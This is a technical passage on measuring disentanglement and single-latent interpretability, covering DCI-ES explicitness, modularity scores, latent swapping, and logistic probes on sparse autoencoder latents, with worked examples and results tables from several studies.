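Choosing one probe hides how the score changes with capacity. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2023), in *DCI-ES*, keep the whole curve. They extend the older DCI scores (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) with a measure of how easily a probe can use the information, called explicitness. The calculation for one factor has four steps:

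1. Train probes with increasing capacities κ₁, …, κ_T, and record the test loss ℓ₁, …, ℓ_T of each.
2. Find the lowest loss, ℓ_min, and the step t_min at which the curve reaches it.
3. Add up the area between the curve and the horizontal line at ℓ_min, from κ₁ to that point:
 A = Σ [(ℓₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ)/2 − ℓ_min] × (κₜ − κₜ₋₁), for t from 2 to t_min.
4. Compare this area with a triangle that represents a steady decline from a baseline loss ℓ_b to the best possible loss ℓ*:
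 E = 1 − A / [½(κ_T − κ₁)(ℓ_b − ℓ*)].

The baseline is usually the loss from always predicting the mean, and ℓ* is usually 0. The explicitness E is 1 when the simplest probe already achieves the lowest loss, 0 when the loss falls linearly as capacity grows, and negative when the loss stays high and falls only near the maximum capacity.

Explicitness (E) does not depend on how much information the latents carry about the factors. A noisy copy of the factors can have E = 1, because extra probe capacity cannot remove the noise. The table shows results for MPI3D with neural-network probes, which received all latents at once. Informativeness is 1 minus the lowest loss.

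| Representation | Disentanglement | Informativeness | Explicitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| True factors plus noise | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Linear mix of the true factors | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| β-VAE (a variant that encourages separate latents) | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Raw pixels | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

The linear mix shows that explicitness and separation are different properties. Every latent mixes all the factors, yet a linear probe on all the latents together recovers the factors perfectly. Explicitness also depends on the type of probe. For the same mix, it was only 0.72 with random forests, which split on one latent at a time.

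Raw pixels score high because a linear probe on thousands of pixels has many more coefficients than a probe on ten latents, so it starts with a lower loss. Eastwood and colleagues found the same effect in autoencoders, whose explicitness rose from 0.72 with 10 latents to 0.93 with 500. Single-latent probes avoid this problem because every probe has one input.

Across 30 representations, explicitness also correlated with average performance on 14 other tasks (0.96 for linear probes and 0.88 for shallow random forests). The choice of tasks makes these figures less impressive. Seven were to predict weighted sums of the factors, and the other seven were to predict whether a factor was above its median. A representation from which simple probes can predict the factors will almost inevitably do well on such tasks.

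In *Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models*, Geyer, Torcinovich and colleagues (2024) tested explicitness on artificial data with ten latents and five factors. When each factor depended on two latents of its own, the disentanglement score was 0.99 and explicitness was 0.75. When each factor depended on five latents and shared some of them, disentanglement fell to 0.41 but explicitness was still 0.74. They conclude that explicitness mainly measures how complicated the mapping is, not how well the factors are separated.

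#### A curve for one latent

For a single latent, a convenient capacity is the number of bins with equal numbers of samples, and a convenient loss is 1 − R². Stretching the latent with any increasing function leaves the bins unchanged, so a latent equal to height cubed has the same curve as one equal to height. These are the losses for the interleaved latent with unlimited data:

| Bins | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
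|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss for z₁ | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Loss for z₂ | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.004 |

If each doubling of the bins counts as one unit of capacity, the explicitness E of z₁ is 0.99. For z₂, the area is 1.81 and the triangle is 2.5, so E = 1 − 1.81/2.5 = 0.28. E for z₂ rises to 0.79 if capacity is the number of bins itself, and falls to −0.06 if the doubling scale stops at 40 bins. *DCI-ES* acknowledges that the score depends on the capacity scale and reports that switching between logarithmic and linear scales mostly preserved the ranking of representations. For a claim about one latent and one factor, however, E is not much use without the curve, because its value varies so much with the scale and range of capacity.

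The number of bins needed to reach a fixed R² is a more stable summary. The interleaved latent reaches 0.75 with 2 bins for z₁ and 20 bins for z₂. The shape of the curve also distinguishes a hidden factor from a weak one. For c = z₁ + 0.1z₂ with Gaussian factors, the R² for z₂ stays near 0.01 at every capacity because c contains little information about z₂.

In practice, measuring the high-capacity end of the curve requires enough data. A latent with 1,000 teeth would need at least 2,000 bins to reach 0.75 for z₂, so the curve would be flat for a dataset of 1,000 samples. A low score at the highest capacity tested therefore rules out only patterns coarse enough to detect with that sample size.

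### Checking a latent against every factor

The first check for a second factor is to read the latent's whole row of the score matrix, off-diagonal entries included, with a flexible probe as well as a linear one. Hsu and colleagues summarise such a row with a modularity score. They divide the largest entry by the sum of the entries, then rescale the result so that it is 0 when the latent is equally informative about all K factors and 1 when it is informative about only one:

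(largest/sum − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K).

The entries are mutual information divided by the factor's entropy. Suppose z₁ and z₂ each take the whole-number values 0 to 9, and c = 10z₁ + z₂. The latent determines both factors, so both entries are 1 and the modularity is 0. If the entries are linear R² values instead, they are 0.99 and 0.01, and the modularity is 0.98. Because the choice of measure can change the score this much, a modularity score means little unless the report states which measure it uses.

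On the 3D Shapes images, a plain autoencoder had an average modularity of only 0.41, although linear classifiers that used all its latents removed 98% of the uncertainty (entropy) about the factors. Hsu and colleagues' method, which restricts each latent to a few discrete values, raised the modularity to 0.95, and linear classifiers then removed 99% of the uncertainty.

A latent can depend on the factors even if every score in its row is low. Suppose c = z₁z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are independent standard Gaussians. The latent stays the same when both factors change sign, so the average of each factor at any value of c is 0, and both R² values are 0. Predicting the latent from all factors together reveals the dependence, with an R² of 1.

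This joint regression can also reveal unlabelled factors. A frozen encoder normally produces the same latents for the same picture, so all variation in a latent comes from the pictures. If c = z₁ + 0.5z₂ and only z₁ has labels, the labelled factors explain 80% of the latent's variance. If the regression is flexible enough, the other 20% must come from something else in the pictures, which could be an unlabelled factor or image noise. Comparing pictures with similar z₁ but very different values of c may show which.

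### Swapping latents and decoding

If the model has a decoder, researchers can change a latent and see how the decoded image changes. Hsu and colleagues moved one latent at a time through its range and decoded the results. With their method, most latents changed one factor, and a few changed two. Geyer and colleagues did the same with a β-VAE trained on 3D Shapes. The latent matched to floor colour using DCI scores also changed the viewing angle, and the one matched to wall colour also changed the floor.

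Lippe and colleagues turned this kind of inspection into a numerical test for CITRIS:

1. Take two test images and choose at random which factors should come from each.
2. Render the picture that has this combination of factors.
3. Encode the two images, combine their latents according to the same choice, and decode the result.
4. Use a separate network, trained with the true labels, to read the factors from the decoded picture, and measure their distance from the intended values.

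The distances run from 0 for a perfect result to 1 for a random one. The table compares them with the probe scores for two versions of the method. CITRIS-VAE learns its encoder and decoder together with the separated latents, while CITRIS-NF starts from a trained autoencoder and learns an invertible map that rearranges the autoencoder's latents.

| Data | Version | R² for own factor | Highest R² for another factor | Swap error |
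|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teapot | CITRIS-VAE | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Teapot | CITRIS-NF | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Seven shapes | CITRIS-VAE | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Seven shapes | CITRIS-NF | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Pong | CITRIS-VAE | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Pong | CITRIS-NF | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The two tests mostly agree. In Pong, however, CITRIS-NF's latents were more predictive of other factors than CITRIS-VAE's, yet its swaps were slightly better. Lippe and colleagues trained on 150,000 images of the teapot and 250,000 of the seven shapes. They report, without giving numbers, that datasets of only 50,000 images still gave good probe scores but noticeably worse swap results for most factors, especially position and rotation.

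A likely reason is that only the probes could adapt to the trained encoder. Lippe and colleagues fitted them on 10,000 labelled images after training, so the probes could fit whatever curve the latents followed. The decoder was already fixed and had to produce images from combinations of latents that might never have occurred together.

A poor swap result therefore has several possible causes besides entanglement. CITRIS-VAE's worst errors on the seven shapes were for the two rotation angles, at 0.54 and 0.71, and its pictures were often too blurry to show the rotation. With the teapot, the most common rotation error was a half turn, which exchanges the handle and the spout and changes few pixels. The network that reads the decoded pictures also makes mistakes. Its average error on the seven shapes was 0.05 even for properly rendered images. Decoding each image without a swap and measuring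 the same distances shows how much error is present before swapping. Only the additional error after swapping can count as evidence of entanglement, and some of it may still come from unfamiliar combinations.

Swapping latents between images can reveal a factor that a linear probe misses. Suppose a model has two latents, the interleaved c₁ = (⌊10z₁⌋ + z₂)/10 and c₂ = 10z₁ − ⌊10z₁⌋, which holds the remaining digits of z₁. If c₁ comes from image A and c₂ from image B, the decoded z₁ is within 0.1 of A's value. The decoded z₂ also comes from A, which shows that c₁ encodes z₂ even though its linear score for z₂ was only 0.01.

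### Encoding a factor and using it

A probe measures how a latent responds to the factors, whereas decoding measures how the picture responds to the latent. The two responses can differ even in a model with two latents and a perfect decoder. Suppose c₁ = z₁ + 0.5z₂ and c₂ = z₂, where the factors z₁ and z₂ are independent standard Gaussians. The decoder recovers the factors as z₁ = c₁ − 0.5c₂ and z₂ = c₂, so changing c₁ with c₂ fixed changes only z₁ in the picture, even though c₁ depends on both factors.

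| Latent | R² for z₁ | R² for z₂ | Factors that change in the picture when only this latent changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | 0.8 | 0.2 | z₁ |
| c₂ | 0 | 1 | z₁ and z₂ |

By the probe's standard, c₁ is entangled and c₂ is a perfect copy of one factor, but in the decoded picture c₁ controls one factor and c₂ controls two. If c₁ is copied from A to B, the decoded z₁ differs from A's value by half the difference between their z₂ values. The mean squared error is half the factor's variance, worse than the 0.2 left by a probe on c₁. Yet c₁ works well as a control, since moving it by 1 always moves z₁ by 1 and leaves z₂ unchanged. c₂ is the better choice for monitoring z₂ and c₁ for adjusting z₁ without side effects, so a test for one purpose can give the wrong answer for the other.

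A probe may also find information that the model does not use. If a third latent, c₃ = z₂, is added to the model with the interleaved c₁, the decoder can read z₂ from c₃ and use only the first digit of c₁. A flexible probe on c₁ then still scores 1 for z₂, but changing the later digits of c₁ has no effect on the decoded image. A researcher can test for this by moving c₁ within a single tooth, for example from 0.32 to 0.38, and checking whether z₂ changes in the image.

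For a model without a decoder, such as a classifier, the equivalent test is to replace the latent with its value from another input and record the change in the output. If the output changes, the model uses the latent. If it does not, the model may still use the latent on other inputs, or another latent may hold a copy that is enough on its own. Replacing both copies at once would distinguish these cases, but the researcher must first find the second copy, which is another reason to read the factor's whole column of the score matrix.

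## Testing the latents of sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained on a model's activations, the numbers inside the model. It turns each set of activations x into a long list of latents and rebuilds x as a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c_m f_m.

Each fⱼ is a fixed direction that the autoencoder learns, and the set of directions is called its dictionary. A latent fires on an input when its value is above zero, and the autoencoder is trained so that only a few latents fire on any one input. Researchers hope that each latent will then represent one recognisable concept, and a single-latent probe is a natural way to check whether it does.

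The usual sample sizes can be far too small for sparse autoencoder latents. If an autoencoder has 8,192 latents and 64 of them fire on each input, an average latent fires on 0.8% of inputs. It then fires about eight times in a sample of 1,000 inputs, and only once or twice in a 20% scoring split. Searching thousands of latents also raises the best score expected by chance, so it matters even more than usual to choose a latent on one set of data and score it on another.

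The factors are also different, usually being labels that people have attached to real data, such as "contains a bus". Suppose buses appear in half the pictures, annotators missed a fifth of them, and a latent fires on exactly the pictures with a bus. Its R² for the label is only 0.67, because the label is wrong in a tenth of the pictures. The model's categories may also differ from the annotators'.

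### The one-latent logistic probe

For a yes-or-no label, the standard single-latent probe is a logistic regression. It predicts that the label is present with probability σ(wc + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and w and b are fitted. The score is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. A perfect probe has a loss of 0, and if the label is present in half the samples, a probe that always predicts 0.5 has a loss of ln 2 = 0.693.

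Leo Gao, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues introduced this probe as a measure of autoencoder quality in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). For each label, they take the lowest loss achieved by any latent, then average these losses over all labels.

Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, used the same measure on an autoencoder trained on several models at once. Their aim was for each latent to have the same meaning in every model. The activations came from CLIP's image encoder, CLIP's text encoder (which received captions) and DINO, a vision model. The labels came from Open Images, a public collection of annotated photographs, and 432 of them had at least 50 positive examples in the test set. For each label, the procedure was:

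1. Sample as many pictures without the label as there are with it.
2. Split the pictures into 70% for fitting, 15% for choosing a latent and 15% for scoring.
3. Shortlist the 20 latents that fire on the most positive pictures in the fitting set.
4. Fit a logistic probe to each, choose the one with the lowest loss on the second set, and report its loss on the third.

The rarest labels have only 100 pictures in total, so 15 are used to choose between 20 latents and another 15 to compute the score. The average over 432 labels is much more reliable than the result for any one label. The shortlist can also exclude a latent that fires on every picture without the label and on none with it, even though such a latent would predict the label perfectly.

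The table gives the average losses. "Shared firing" means the same latents must fire for all three models. "Cross-training" means the latents computed from one model must also rebuild the activations of the others. The last column gives the agreement between models, from 0 to 1, based on comparing the labels of the 50 pictures that activate each latent most strongly. USAE is an earlier method for training one autoencoder on several models.

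| Autoencoder | Loss, CLIP images | Loss, CLIP captions | Loss, DINO | Agreement between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC (shared firing, cross-training) | 0.535 | 0.565 | 0.541 | 0.80 |
| Shared firing only | 0.534 | 0.494 | 0.519 | 0.73 |
| Cross-training only | 0.499 | 0.536 | 0.517 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.524 | 0.490 | 0.527 | 0.17 |
| USAE | 0.637 | 0.647 | 0.649 | 0.22 |

For comparison, a latent that fires on 40% of the pictures with a label, and on no others, has a loss of 0.53. If it fires on only 15% of them, the loss is 0.64. So even the best latent for a typical label is far from a reliable detector.

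The full SPARC method has the highest agreement between models but also the highest loss of the four variants in every column. A latent can mean the same thing in three models without matching any of the annotators' labels. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues warn that the probe assumes each labelled attribute has its own latent, and that differences in loss may not reflect interpretability or usefulness. They use the losses mainly to compare methods under identical conditions.

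### Why a logistic probe is a monotone test

Since wc + b is linear in c and σ is increasing, the predicted probability σ(wc + b) can only rise with the latent or only fall with it. The same limit applies to AUROC, another common score for binary labels. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example has a higher latent value than a random negative one, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 for a useless latent and 1 for a perfect one.

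Suppose a latent is 0 for pictures without a vehicle, 1 for pictures with a car and 2 for pictures with a bus. Half the pictures show a car, a quarter show a bus and a quarter show neither. The latent determines whether there is a car, but the label is present only at the middle value:

| Probe for "car" | Loss |
|---|---|
| Logistic curve in the latent's value | 0.693 |
| Logistic curve in whether the latent fires | 0.477 |
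| A separate probability for each value | 0 |

The best-fitting logistic function of the latent's value is flat, so it does no better than guessing, and AUROC is 0.5. A probe that uses only whether the latent fires does better here, because it separates the pictures without vehicles from the rest. In other cases it would do worse, because it ignores how strongly the latent fires.

SPARC doesn't make clear which of the two versions it used. The main text describes a probe on the latent's value, but the appendix says that each value was first converted to a yes or no for whether the latent fires. If the appendix is right, a nonlinear probe on the same input could not have scored better, because a function of a yes-or-no input has at most two values, and a linear probe can already fit both.

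If 98% of a sparse latent's values are zero, a nonlinear probe cannot use twenty bins with equal numbers of samples, because nearly all the bin edges would fall at zero. It is better to give zero its own bin and divide the positive values into groups of equal size. A spline can likewise use a constant for zero and a smooth curve for the positive values, which also allows a jump where the latent starts to fire.

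Mutual information also assumes no particular shape for the relationship. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) ranks all 2,304 neurons of TabPFN, a model for tabular data, by their mutual information with each medical diagnosis code. A high rank does not mean that a neuron carries much information about the code, because some neuron always comes first. In one of the paper's four prediction tasks, the selected neuron had the highest possible rank but was not statistically significant after correction for the search.

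### Latents that cover part of a factor's range

Sparse latents cause a different problem for continuous factors. Let z be uniform between 0 and 1, and let a latent be zero when z is below 0.9 and equal to z above that. When the latent fires, the probe can recover z exactly. Otherwise its best prediction is 0.45, the middle of the remaining range. The mean squared error is then 0.9 × 0.9²/12, which is 0.9³ = 0.729 of the variance of z (1/12). The highest R² any probe can reach is therefore 0.271.

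Now let the latent equal z between 0.4 and 0.5 and be zero elsewhere. It again gives z exactly for a tenth of the inputs. But the average of z over the other inputs is 0.506, so knowing that the latent is zero hardly changes the best guess of z, and the highest possible R² is 0.004.

Both results follow from one formula. For a latent that fires on an interval of width w centred on m, and is exact there, the best R² is

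12w(m − 0.5)²/(1 − w) + w³.

The first term comes from knowing whether the latent fires, and the second from knowing its value when it fires. With w = 0.1, the second term is 0.001, so knowing the exact value adds almost nothing to R².

| Latent | Best R² | Part due to firing | R² among inputs where it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equals z above 0.9, otherwise 0 | 0.271 | 0.270 | 1 |
| Equals 1 above 0.9, otherwise 0 | 0.270 | 0.270 | 0 |
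| Equals z between 0.4 and 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 1 |

Ten latents of the third kind, one for each tenth of the range, together determine z completely, because one of them always fires and its value is z. This arrangement is called tiling. The latents' separate scores run from 0.271 at the two ends of the range to 0.004 in the middle. A researcher who tested only the middle latents would wrongly conclude that the model does not encode z, because the encoding is spread across all ten.

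It helps to score whether a latent fires separately from its value when it does. The first step is to plot how often the latent fires at each level of the factor. The third latent always fires when the factor is between 0.4 and 0.5 and never fires elsewhere, so the plot shows an unmistakable relationship despite the R² of 0.004. For a yes-or-no label, the equivalent is to report the fraction of positive examples that make the latent fire and the fraction of its firings that occur on positive examples.

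The second step is to fit and score a probe only on inputs where the latent fires. This R² can be misleadingly low, because the factor varies little among those inputs. Suppose we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to the third latent whenever it fires. This is about the same as the spread of z within the interval, so R² among firing inputs is about 0.5. The same noise on a latent that covered the whole range would give an R² of 0.99. Reporting the typical error in the factor's own units, here about 0.02, avoids this problem.

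### Single latents in a neutrino model

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides et al., 2026) applied strict single-latent tests to PolarBERT, a network that estimates a neutrino's direction from flashes of light recorded by sensors in the Antarctic ice. The data were simulated, so the true directions were known. PolarBERT summarises each event in 256 numbers, which the main autoencoder converted into 1,024 latents. On average, 16 of these fired per event.

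A latent first had to reach an AUROC of 0.75 for a concept on one set of events. The researchers then matched positive and negative events on properties such as total light and number of pulses, and the latent had to stay predictive. This ruled out latents that only tracked one of those properties. Finally, they tested the latent again on new events.

One of the concepts was the size of PolarBERT's own error in direction. A linear probe on all 256 numbers predicted it with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the tests. The same was true of the shape of the light pattern, for which the paper gives R² values on new events:

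| Property of the event | Linear probe, all latents | Best single latent | Latents needed for 90% of the full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0.78 | 0.36 | 32 |
| Straightness | 0.53 | 0.12 | 128 |
| Vertical extent | 0.67 | 0.10 | 256 |
| Concentration of light | 0.51 | 0.05 | 256 |

The single-latent scores come from straight-line fits. A curve might do somewhat better, and this would be easy to check with about 70,000 events for fitting. The last column gives upper limits, because the method added latents one at a time and may have missed a smaller set that works as well.

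One latent that did pass fires on bright events with little noise. It separated them from dim, noisy events with an AUROC of 0.91, or 0.79 after matching. But it was useless for picking out the 20% of events with the most accurate directions, because it fires on only 14% of events and is zero for all the others. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained a linear readout of all 256 numbers for this purpose, and the 20% of events it ranked best had a median error of 3.2 degrees, compared with 51.3 degrees for all events.

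Another latent shows why averages can't replace a probe. Its average value rose almost steadily with the brightness of the event, with a rank correlation of 0.92, yet its AUROC for telling bright events from dim ones was 0.53, hardly better than chance. Averaging removes the variation between events, whereas a probe has to predict the factor for each event despite that variation. For example, if a latent has a correlation of only 0.05 with a Gaussian factor, and 60,000 events are divided into ten equal groups by that factor, the latent's group averages have a correlation of about 0.97 with the factor.

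The results also depended on the autoencoder. At the last layer of PolarBERT, the best latent for an event's depth in the ice had an AUROC of 0.60, while an autoencoder trained on the second layer had a latent with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers trained the last-layer autoencoder four times with different random seeds, a latent for bright, clean events appeared every time and passed every matched test in three of the four runs. A latent for noisy events passed them all in only one run. A claim that a model has no latent for a concept therefore needs evidence from several layers and several seeds.

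A latent could pass the tests without the model using it. Setting the bright-event latent to zero changed the direction error by 0.03 degrees, about as much as removing unrelated latents did. But it clearly raised the error predicted by a second output network, which the researchers had trained to estimate how far off each direction was.

### Why autoencoders may spread a factor out

Tiling can reduce an autoencoder's training loss, which combines the error in rebuilding the activations with a penalty for firing. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small autoencoders on points around a circle. Each latent fired on one arc, and adding latents shortened the arcs and kept lowering the loss until there were dozens of latents.

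Single-latent scores are low for such a code. If ten latents divide the circle into equal arcs, each predicts the point on the circle with an R² of about 0.11. Scoring a latent only on inputs where it fires doesn't help much. The latent's value is highest in the middle of its arc and falls off equally on both sides, so it shows how far the point is from the middle but not on which side.

Michaud and colleagues also worked out how tiling would affect a large autoencoder. In their model, the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to 1/n^β. If β is smaller than α, common features keep taking up additional latents, and the number of features with at least one latent grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), where N is the total number of latents. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, a thousand times as many latents would cover only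 about 316 times as many features. In one simulation with a single continuous feature and many on-or-off ones, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in real models, and one of their results is evidence against it. When the distance of the points from the centre also varied, the autoencoders did not tile, and the loss soon stopped falling. Michaud and colleagues expect heavy tiling to show up as latents with almost parallel directions fⱼ, so groups of such latents are good candidates for a joint probe.

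A factor can also be spread across latents without any tiling. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai et al., 2026) shows this for a linear autoencoder, a simplified version without sparsity. Rotating its latents, and its directions to match, leaves the reconstructed activations unchanged. A linear probe on all the latents also performs just as well, because it can undo the rotation. But if one of 16 independent latents with equal variance was a copy of the factor, a rotation can leave each of the 16 with an R² of 1/16, or about 0.06. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that any single latent encodes a factor.

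Sparsity discourages such spreading. If only one of two latents fires, with a value of 1, rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes both fire with a magnitude of 0.71. This doubles the number of active latents and raises a penalty on the sum of their magnitudes from 1 to 1.41. The argument therefore shows that spreading is possible, but not that training will produce it, as Gupte and colleagues acknowledge.

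One study trained two language models for five generations on text written by the previous generation, and trained matched copies on real text. It then adapted an existing autoencoder to each generation. In Pythia-160M, the adapted autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as in the copies trained on real text, and probes on all its latents also performed about as well. Probes restricted to the best one, two or five latents did worse, which suggests that the information had become spread across more latents. In the larger Gemma-2-2B, adapting the autoencoder mostly repaired this loss. Each model went through the five generations only once, so the difference between the two models could be partly due to chance.

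### Codes with more latents than factors

Two of the code designs that Joshi and colleagues tested spread each factor over several latents. One of them, as in the tiling example, splits each factor's range into intervals and gives each interval its own latent, so exactly one of the factor's latents is active for any sample. If the factor is uniformly distributed and has ten on-or-off latents, the best latent has a correlation of 0.52 with the factor. MCC would therefore be 0.52 even though the code always identifies the right tenth of the range.

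The other design replaces a factor with its sine and cosine. If the factor covers enough of the circle, neither one determines the angle by itself, so neither latent can get a perfect single-latent score. For angles between −90 and 90 degrees, the sine alone is enough.

The disentanglement part of DCI stayed near 1 for both designs, because each latent is informative about only one factor, but it overrated linear mixtures. As the number of latents rose from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors, the score of a fully mixed code rose from about 0.42 to 0.80, although the latents were as mixed as before. Every metric stayed stable only for codes in which each extra latent is a rescaled copy of a factor. Joshi and colleagues recommend using several metrics for large codes and comparing each large code with one that has as many latents as factors.

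A simple check for a real autoencoder is to score the best latent, then the best two, five and so on, up to all of them. If the score is low for one latent but high for a small group, the factor is spread over that group. If the score stays low with all the latents, the autoencoder has probably lost the factor, or the probe cannot detect it.

### When individual factors can be recovered

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) proves that spreading can be avoided. It studies networks trained to classify inputs with sparse underlying factors, at most k of which are nonzero at once. If the network has enough dimensions and the true labels depend on the factors in a suitable way, its activations determine every factor individually, even when there are more factors than dimensions. The main condition is that no two sets of k active factors can produce the same activations.

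Suppose three factors point in directions 0, 60 and 120 degrees in a two-dimensional space, and their values are never negative. The condition holds if only one factor is active at a time, because the direction of the activations shows which one it is and their length gives its value. It fails if two can be active together, because the first and third factors, each at value 1, produce the same activations as the second factor alone at value 1.

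A factor such as a ball's height has a value in every picture, so it fits the assumption of sparsity poorly. The theorem also only shows that a unique answer exists, and a trained autoencoder may not find it.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this on synthetic data in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. They sampled sparse factors and mixed them linearly into a smaller number of activations, so they knew both the true factors and the true dictionary. They then trained autoencoders on the activations. In the hardest test, they held out combinations of factors. For example, the training data could contain the first factor with the second and the second with the third, while the test data contained the first with the third.

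The autoencoders failed on the new combinations. To find out why, the researchers kept the learned dictionary but replaced the autoencoder's one-step calculation of the latents with a slow search for the best sparse code for each input. This did not fix the failure. The same search with the true dictionary recovered the factors almost perfectly, so the main problem was that the autoencoders had learned the wrong directions.

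The autoencoder can therefore cause a low single-latent score even when the factor is recoverable from the model's activations. A linear probe on the activations is a useful comparison, but it can also miss a recoverable factor. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that, with a million possible concepts and 100 active at once, a nonlinear method can recover them from about 920 dimensions, whereas a linear one needs about 20,000, which is more than the roughly 4,000 that many language models have.
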